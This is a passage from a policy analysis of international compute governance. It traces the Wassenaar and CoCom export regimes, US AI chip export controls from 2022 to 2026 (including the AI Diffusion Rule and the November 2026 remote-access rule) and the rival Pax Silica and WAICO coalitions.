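Russia has used this power extensively since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Lind and Mastanduno write that it has obstructed updates to the lists and used the information exchange to gather intelligence. It has also blocked new members for some time, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains that the other members cannot expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and any attempt would need all 42 votes, including Russia's.

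In 2024 other members began adopting new controls without Wassenaar's approval. France restricted quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February, and Britain, Canada and Norway introduced their own controls later in the year. In September the United States created an exception to its licensing rules, covering 24 technologies, for countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the technologies, including Japan, which had already joined the Netherlands in restricting chipmaking equipment. The exception gives governments a reason to match American rules without a treaty or a threat, because their companies can then buy these technologies more freely.

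The European Union took longer because it needed a legal way to adopt controls that Russia had kept off the Wassenaar lists. Its ministers asked for one in May 2024, as Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits to the EU's own list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

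Wassenaar was still operating in 2026, with South Korea in the chair. In August, the head of its secretariat said that it still had 42 members and updated its control lists every year (Molnár, 2026, *General Debate Statement*). The secretariat has an interest in presenting the arrangement as healthy, but SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found no significant effort during 2025 to dismantle such bodies. Countries outside Wassenaar, including Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, use similar lists.

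Wassenaar's usefulness makes it harder to replace. Wolf and Weinstein (2022) called for a new regime among a core group of "techno-democracies". According to CSIS, this would be difficult because many countries' laws rely on the Wassenaar lists and European governments fear that a new body would openly target China. The United States has gathered partners in Pax Silica, a separate coalition for the AI supply chain. Countries' parallel controls have kept the rules up to date where Wassenaar could not, but companies must now deal with national lists that do not fully match.

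### American leadership or a shared threat

Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment*, mainly credits American leadership with holding CoCom together. That leadership involved compromise as well as pressure. In 1954 the United States accepted shorter lists of controlled goods, and in return the other members tacitly agreed to enforce them better. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s with a narrow embargo, but its discipline slackened in the 1970s as the United States itself sought more exceptions. Washington's example should have mattered less if American power alone had made the other members comply.

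Others credit the common fear of the Soviet Union. The embargo list grew when the Korean War began and shrank when it ended. CoCom closed soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no military rival. If dominance were enough, the regime should have been easy to sustain then. But CoCom's end doesn't clearly favor one explanation over the other, because the American government had also lost interest in the embargo. The talks on its successor are better evidence, because the United States still cared about Russian arms sales to Iran, the Europeans cared much less, and the United States gave way.

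However, a shared threat did not produce agreement by itself. Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which were directly exposed to a Soviet attack, were especially wary of economic warfare. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 did not prevent the pipeline dispute three years later. Most plausibly, fear of the Soviet Union determined roughly how much the allies would restrict, and American leadership determined how well they kept to those restrictions. CoCom still lasted 44 years, almost twice the average for the defunct organisations in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study.

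In later work, Mastanduno and Lind give the threat considerable weight. They expect controls on China to be harder to maintain than CoCom's, partly because the Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese threat and South Korea and Taiwan fear provoking Beijing. Trade with the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies never exceeded 10 percent of CoCom countries' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. There is also no longer a committee like CoCom, whose decisions applied to every member at the same time. Washington now negotiates with one government after another, and Chinese companies have used the delays to stock up on chips and chipmaking machines.

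## American chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China before any ally had agreed to do the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, did not need a treaty or a vote by a committee like CoCom. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and items meant for Chinese supercomputers.

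Over the next four years BIS extended its controls to dozens of other countries, and finally to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. No other state has come as close as the United States to setting worldwide terms for compute. It also held the kind of chokepoint that Baruch lacked in 1946, so the controls show what a regime's founder can do when other countries need its goods.

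### How an American rule reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The controls work mainly through licences. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to certain countries must apply to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. But TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, where American law would not normally apply.

BIS can use the foreign direct product rule to control goods from foreign factories, even goods with no American parts, if they are the direct product of American software, technology or essential equipment, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. If a company in Shenzhen designs an advanced chip without American components but TSMC makes it with American machines, TSMC may need permission from BIS to deliver it. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain American parts, usually once these make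 up 25 percent of the product, or 10 percent for countries under sanctions, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

Washington can enforce its export controls abroad because foreign chipmakers cannot do without American suppliers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can put a company on its Entity List, which bars anyone from selling it controlled goods without a licence. Taiwan has not told TSMC to defy Washington, whereas European governments told their manufacturers to do so in the pipeline dispute of 1982.

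Deciding which chips to control has been difficult. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The 2022 rule applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more only if they could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but were otherwise similar to the controlled chips.

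In October 2023 BIS replaced its test of connection speed with one of performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. Density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and the test stops manufacturers from replacing one powerful processor with several small ones that each stay below the limit. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 500 square millimetres would have passed the old test, but its density of 8 is well above the new limit of 5.92.

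The 2023 revision also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS had seen Chinese companies using third countries to get restricted goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). A founder that wants to deny goods to one country can thus end up regulating many others whose only involvement is trading with both sides.

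### Dutch and Japanese alignment

The 2022 rule also restricted the machines that China would need to make its own advanced chips. Restricting American machines was not enough, because Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell theirs. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in early 2023 to impose controls. Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, so Chinese buyers had almost eleven months after the American rule to order Dutch machines.

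Washington acted first and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to follow. After they adopted their restrictions, BIS added equipment to its own list, apparently to match theirs. The three governments ended up with similar rules without a joint text. This is close to the mix of imposition and bargaining that Levy and colleagues expected in most regimes.

In December 2024 BIS went further by removing the minimum share of American content for some chipmaking equipment, so a single American chip could bring a foreign machine under American rules. It exempted companies in certain allied countries from some of the new controls. Allied governments thus had good reason to write their own restrictions, since otherwise Washington would regulate their companies directly.

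South Korea fared worse. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China and had standing permission to bring in American equipment. BIS's *News and Updates* records that the agency withdrew this permission in August 2025, calling it a loophole that no American-owned factory enjoyed. BIS said it would license the factories' existing operations, but not expansion or better technology. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) reports that BIS expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year. The Korean companies had relied on a permission that Washington could cancel alone, and they had no committee in which to object.

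### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere outside the United States, but relaxed this requirement to different degrees for different countries.

Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, had almost unrestricted access to the chips. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo had none. Every other country was in a middle group whose chip imports were limited. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) gives India, Israel, Poland and the UAE as examples of the middle group, and compares the scheme to the Allied powers' rationing in the First World War.

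The limit for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP over the three years from 2025 to 2027, or about 49,000 H100s at 16,000 TPP each. Suppose a university in Poland wants 1,000 H100s, a telephone company 20,000 and a local cloud company 40,000. The university's order would not count towards the limit, because the rule exempted buyers of up to about 1,700 H100s a year. According to JD Supra, the seller still had to notify BIS before any exempt shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more. The other two orders total 60,000, so Poland would exceed its limit by about 11,000.

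The Polish cloud company could solve the problem by applying to become a "national validated end user". This status allowed a company to build data centres in specified countries if it met American conditions on security and on its dealings with embargoed countries. It gave access to some 300,000 H100s, more than six times the allowance for an entire country. The telephone company could then buy its 20,000 chips from the national allowance. If the cloud company did not have this status, Hughes Hubbard & Reed point out, the two companies would compete for the same allowance.

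American and allied cloud companies had an easier path because they could become "universal validated end users". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes this status as a single authorisation to build data centres anywhere except embargoed countries. In return, the companies had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country of the middle group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's entire national allowance.

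The allowance was still large enough to train a powerful model. A developer that ran all 49,000 chips at 40 percent of full speed could have done 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS set the same figure as the threshold for a new control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but the control covered only models whose developers keep the weights secret. A training run ten times larger would have taken about 19 months on the same chips. The rule would have let middle-group countries use advanced AI widely and train some models, but kept them behind the frontier unless their companies accepted American conditions.

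### Security in return for access

Supporters of the rule worried about where the next large data centres would be. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the Malaysian capacity was for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. Patel also said ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the RAND Corporation, described a cluster of Nvidia chips in Malaysia across the street from a Chinese-operated data centre.

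Washington had more influence before a country received the chips than it would have afterwards. Under the rule, it would have used that influence to secure data centres against theft and to find out who was renting them. The rule also offered the same terms to every country in the middle group, so a government could see in advance what it would gain by cooperating. For countries that had preferred the open market, the arrangement was a club of the kind Gruber describes.

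The opponents' most obvious complaint was about the list of allies, which included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. The rule therefore treated Poland, a NATO member, less favourably than Germany, though both are in the same single market. When BIS abandoned the rule, it said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". American chip companies objected that countries facing a limit on American chips would turn to Chinese ones.

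This second objection depends on whether Chinese companies had chips to sell. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Supplying one country's full three-year allowance would have taken about a tenth of that output each year, assuming each Huawei chip had about four-fifths the performance of an H100. China could have supplied a few countries for political reasons, but not the whole middle group, and it needed the chips at home. The objection is stronger in the longer run, because a guaranteed foreign market would help Huawei expand.

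The rule did not settle the argument, because BIS decided not to enforce it. BIS announced the decision on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. In the four months since the rule was issued, the United States had changed administrations but kept its lead.

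On the same day, BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The new administration was lifting the cap on American chips while trying to frighten countries away from the Chinese alternative. Both measures gave countries a reason to stay within the American system.

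### Eighteen months of reversals

The rules for China itself changed as often as those for everyone else.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with 15 percent of the revenue for the US government | Looser |
| September 2025 | Restrictions on companies at least half-owned by listed ones | Tighter |
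| November 2025 | Suspension of the September rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for the UAE government and certain companies | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, with a total processing performance (TPP) just under the 2023 limits. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the second Trump administration at first continued its predecessor's policy, and in April 2025 it began requiring a license to sell the chip to China. By August it had agreed to allow sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged their companies from buying it.

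On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has almost seven times the total processing performance of the H20. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

Under the H200 rule, the exporter had to show that sales to China would not reduce supply to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the Chinese buyer had to screen its customers. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. If Americans bought 600,000 H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 300,000, about six times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland over three years.

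But H200 exports were still minimal in July 2026, so the legal limit was a poor guide to how much China would buy. A founder cannot gain much by threatening to withhold chips from a government that would rather its companies bought domestic ones.

The September 2025 rule on affiliates closed a gap that had let companies on the Entity List trade through subsidiaries with other names. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, reports that BIS suspended the rule after trade negotiations with China. The suspension was later extended to 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's summary of later notices. This shows that the United States was willing to trade away parts of the controls for economic concessions. That may be a sensible use of leverage, but an ally that has restricted its own companies for security may wonder why it should bear the cost.

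Individual deals also replaced the Diffusion Rule's general formula. The UAE got its better treatment partly for supporting American military operations and partly for promising to match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United States. Such a deal can be generous to the country that gets it, but other countries cannot tell what they would have to offer for the same terms.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

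Until late 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one in a third country. BIS had ruled in 2023 that exporters could not send chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it had not clearly applied this rule to computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, as data centres there rented them to Chinese customers.

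On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips, and it put the rule into force four days later. In its announcement, BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

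The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another embargoed country. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among sites that share their workloads.

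The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Brazil buys them for local customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese developer, its owner needs permission from BIS. BIS has few inspectors abroad, so it makes exporters check the buyers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the operator refuses, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping anything.

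Existing operators with Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". This threat is much less effective against a data centre that does not plan to expand than against one that will need new American chips. BIS will decide applications case by case, so some Chinese customers may keep their access. The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show.

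The same document requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it says have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips going to about 40 other countries already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In the five new countries, buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporters report shipments monthly. An American cloud company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one, as under the Diffusion Rule.

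| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Remote access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries needing licences | All, with exceptions for 18 allies | About 45, plus data centres anywhere that serve Chinese companies |
| Limit on quantity | 790 million TPP for each middle-group country | 12 million TPP for embargoed countries' companies at one data centre or linked group |
| Main duty of operators | Meet security and location conditions | Know who owns their customers |
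| Secret model weights | Licence from 10^26 operations | No control |

The new rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule but keeps some of its reach. It drops the ranking of all countries, which had offended allies, and concentrates on China and the places where chips may be diverted. It still puts some friendly countries at a disadvantage. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers of advanced chips in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" and will face disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

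Its legal basis is doubtful. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along, so companies that relied on the earlier advice could find that they have been breaking the law for three years. BIS may win in court, but when a regime's founder reinterprets old rules in this way, members have less of the certainty that Keohane thought made regimes worth keeping.

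Pressure has had some effect on host governments. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. About a week later, BIS put seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List. If Malaysia shares what data centres disclose, Washington would get information that it could not easily collect itself.

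### How fast the leverage erodes

Chinese developers can escape American leverage by making chips, smuggling them, renting them or learning to use fewer of them.

China's own chips are improving. SemiAnalysis found in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend chips into one system, had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system but used almost four times as much electricity. A country with plenty of electricity can accept the higher consumption. But Huawei needs more than five times as many chips per system, and it has trouble making enough of them without ASML's best machines and foreign high-bandwidth memory.

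How long China needs to catch up depends on how fast both countries expand production. Suppose Chinese output starts at 2 percent of American output, the upper end of Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate for 2026, and American output doubles every year. Chinese output would then reach half the American level in about eight years if it tripled every year, and in less than five if it quadrupled. If it only doubled, it would stay at 2 percent of American output, and the absolute gap would grow.

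Smuggling is faster but limited in scale. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the smuggling. The middle estimate is almost three times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-group country over three years, but under 1 percent of Epoch AI's later worldwide count. Smuggling could therefore supply a few important developers but not a national industry.

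The record of punishment for violations is mixed. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, agreed to pay $252 million for sending machines to China through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. The fine was twice the value of the machines, the legal maximum, but it came about four years after the shipments. A fine of that size deters a seller who would make a 50 percent profit on each illegal shipment only if the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. Prison sentences increase the deterrent for individuals.

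Rented chips probably gave Chinese developers more computing power than smuggled ones did, if Patel's description of Malaysia is accurate. The November rule targets rented chips. Its threshold is strict for training, since a developer running 750 H100s at 40 percent of full speed would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. It limits use much less, because a company can answer users' questions from many separate data centres, each below the threshold, while training requires closely connected chips.

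Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If this continues for three years, a result that now takes 10^26 operations will take less than one-twentieth as many, and the developer with 750 rented chips could reach it in under six months. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months for each halving.

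Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, lag about four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies release many of the strongest open models, so America's lead of several years in chips has given it a lead of only a few months in capability. This gap is an imperfect measure of the controls' effect, because Chinese developers have trained on chips they bought before the controls, on legal but weaker chips such as the H20, and on rented chips. They can also learn from American models' published methods and outputs. The gap could grow if they lose access to these sources.

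### The case that the lead will widen

Those who expect the American lead to grow use the same production figures. Chinese output can rise every year and still fall further behind if American companies expand faster, and their spending plans for 2026 make that quite likely. The controls on chipmaking machines also take effect slowly. A Chinese factory can run for years on equipment it stockpiled before 2023, but it needs spare parts and better machines to keep up with each new generation of chips.

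On this view, greater efficiency does not help the country with fewer chips catch up. An improvement that lets a Chinese developer do the same work with half the compute also lets an American developer do twice as much with the compute it has. More compute also allows more experiments, which is how researchers find many of these improvements. The four-month lag fits this view because a follower can stay close behind for years without taking the lead.

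The shift of compute from training to use may favour the leader even more. A developer trains a model once but needs chips for every question users ask and every hour AI agents work. A Chinese company could match an American model but lack the chips to serve as many customers. Once AI systems do a significant part of AI research, the country with more chips could run more automated researchers, and its lead might become self-reinforcing.

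The same shift also makes weaker chips useful. The H20 is poor at training compared with the H100 but has faster memory, which matters a lot when a model is answering users. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by using more electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that delays with permits and power lines may shrink the American lead in data centres.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. The evidence for a short lead concerns what the best model can do, while the evidence for a long one concerns how much computing power a country has. Both can be true for several years. Washington would then keep strong leverage over countries that want to use AI on a large scale, and could ask for inspections or security measures in return for chips. It would have much less power to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, since a competitor with far fewer chips might develop it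 within months.

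## Pax Silica and its Chinese-led rival

While the Commerce Department was changing its chip rules on its own, the State Department sought partners and in December 2025 launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. China founded a rival organisation seven months later. Pax Silica's members control most of the chokepoints in the compute supply chain, so they could enforce strict rules if they agreed on any, but so far they have agreed on very little.

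### From seven signatories to twenty-five

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American think tank, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended the founding summit on 12 December without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, although some early accounts listed them as signatories. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that Taiwan attended as a guest. The founding signatories therefore did not include the home governments of ASML and TSMC.

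Pax Silica grew quickly. Qatar signed in January 2026, as MeriTalk reported, and India in February. Ten new members joined in a single week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reports that the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Union joined around then. By August, Pax Silica had 25 signatories. The list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), published in late June, did not include Taiwan.

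Joining commits a government to very little, because the founding declaration is non-binding, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. Its signatories "encourage" joint projects, "seek" trusted networks, "intend" to cooperate more closely on security and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no chip quotas for members, no limit on training runs and no reporting requirements.

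Even these mild commitments exist in two versions. NE Global printed the text from the December summit, and the Lithuanian government's website has an undated *Pax Silica Declaration* that is noticeably softer.

| Subject | December 2025 text | Text on the Lithuanian government's website |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Recalls his call for American leadership | No mention |
| Dependencies to reduce | "Coercive" | "Excessive" |
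| Enforcement of technology controls | Coordination against "countries or entities of concern" | Cooperation, with no target |
| Overcapacity | "State-backed" | No mention of state backing |
| Data centres and networks | Free from the control of countries or entities of concern | "Trusted" |

Most of the missing words concerned China. It is unclear which governments signed which version, but someone evidently wanted the changes and the United States allowed them.

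In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which favours economic growth over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said at the time that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". In an earlier talk at the Hudson Institute, he described the aim of making American-led systems "the global default". A coalition with these goals may become good at protecting and selling chips, but it would have to change its goals before it could limit how its own members use the chips.

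One of its projects might still be useful to a stricter regime. Pax Pass, a planned platform for members that ship valuable AI goods through Panama, combines pre-approved processing with cargo verification. Helberg presented it as a way to reduce delays, but the records needed to speed up a trusted shipment of chips could also help a government find out where the chips went.

### What the ten signed in San Francisco

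On 15 November 2026 ten members, the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The count was still ten two days later (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). Neither the Netherlands nor any other member of the European Union signed.

The declaration, which Tulsa Today reproduces in full, consists mainly of two definitions. "Sensitive technologies" are the goods, software, materials, knowledge and components essential to AI supply chains, along with the means of producing them. They count as sensitive if acquiring them could give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage" over the signatories, or if their unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the signatories' security.

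An H100 or one of ASML's machines would surely meet this definition. A secret set of model weights probably would too, since the definition includes software and knowledge. The definition gives little guidance beyond the obvious cases. CoCom's members argued over a list of particular goods, and BIS uses a number for processing performance, but the San Francisco signatories have neither a list nor a number. Two of them could accept every word of the definition and still disagree about whether to let China buy Nvidia's H20. The signatories also left "hostile actors" undefined and did not mention China.

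"Critical infrastructure" covers the physical and digital systems that AI supply chains depend on and whose disruption, hostile control or data exposure would cause significant harm. The examples are ports, transport, communications and logistics networks, the energy and information systems behind them, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. Data centres are not listed, although the definition is broad enough to include them. Their omission is odd for a regime on compute, and suggests that the drafters were thinking more about moving goods safely than about who ends up using the chips.

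The signatories took on no specific duties. They declared a "common understanding" and reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", which leaves each government with whatever controls it already has. The text contains no deadlines, penalties or procedure for settling disputes.

Their most concrete promise was to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five:

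- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI itself

*Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. If officials meet regularly, they may build the contacts and shared information that Keohane thought hold regimes together. The security group is the natural place to write common rules on protecting data centres, but its name alone does not show whether its members intend to write any.

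Washington convened the meeting but did not get everything it wanted in the bargaining, even on vocabulary. The text refers throughout to "super intelligence", the term the Trump administration has used for AI since an executive order in September, but for some participants, according to a footnote, it means "artificial intelligence". The wording on enforcement and on "excessive" dependencies also matches the softer version of the founding declaration.

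The United States acted alone on export controls, the matter that affected its partners most. BIS announced its new rule on rented chips on the day of the signing, and the same document required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. Singapore was a founder of Pax Silica and had just signed the new declaration, but BIS treated it much like Indonesia and Brazil, which had joined China's organisation.

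### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

That organisation is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. At least five more countries signed on 31 July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

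China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents it as a platform for cooperation on innovation and a response to poorer countries' wish to close the digital technology gap. According to The Times of Central Asia, Beijing also offers open models, worker training and a larger role for developing countries in setting international rules. These offers are attractive to governments that Washington has mostly treated as places through which chips might be diverted.

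WAICO has a founding treaty and a headquarters, while Pax Silica has only declarations, so the Chinese-led body looks more durable on paper. Its membership is much weaker, however, because China is the only founder named above that could deny the others an important part of the compute supply chain. Members can download Chinese open models without anyone's permission, but running them for millions of users takes chips, and China has few to spare. WAICO is therefore a fairly good alternative to Pax Silica for a country that wants models, but a poor one for a country that wants a large data centre.

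China's stated objection to Pax Silica is that it divides countries. The day after the San Francisco signing, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "forming exclusive groupings". This principle suits China, which Pax Silica leaves out. Beijing has used its near-monopolies in critical minerals to retaliate in trade disputes, and it is considering limits on foreign access to some of its own leading models. But it has applied the principle to membership of WAICO at least once. China let Kazakhstan become a founder even though Kazakhstan's AI minister had signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington three weeks before the ceremony in Shanghai.

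### The letter telling 35 countries to choose

Kazakhstan's double membership alarmed Washington. Reuters reported on 14 August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement (*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, Straits Times). The draft urged governments to "choose deliberately". Without naming China, it described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that countries that joined both would lose their place in the coalition.

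There is no public sign that Washington sent the letter. The draft was undated, and the State Department refused to comment on it. Later in August, IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* reported that the letter had not been sent and could still change. The 35 governments therefore had no official letter to answer, although some reacted to the leak. IntelliNews (2026) describes dismissive responses from Kazakhstan and from Uzbekistan, which had signed up to WAICO while seeking closer cooperation with the United States.

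Kazakhstan did not give way, and it still belonged to both bodies in late October, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. It was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO. At the Shanghai conference, its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, stood at Xi Jinping's right for the group photograph and said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI. RUSI argues that Kazakhstan joined the two bodies because it needs technology from both powers and wants some say in the rules.

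The episode suggests that the threat was weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, reports that members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, which a government would regret losing but could do without. BIS controls access to the chips themselves and does not require buyers to be members of Pax Silica. Washington also had something to lose, because Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals that chipmakers need and that the coalition was created partly to secure. Expelling Kazakhstan for being too close to China would have pushed a supplier of those minerals further towards China.

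### Who gains what, and whether anyone imposed it

The Netherlands and the UAE hold very different positions as members. The Dutch government controls exports of ASML's machines and had already restricted sales to China in 2023, so its signature in June 2026 gave Washington mainly political support rather than new controls. The Dutch gained access to joint projects, and perhaps a chance to be heard when Washington next wants to tighten the rules on equipment. They had little to lose by waiting six months to join and then staying out of the San Francisco Declaration.

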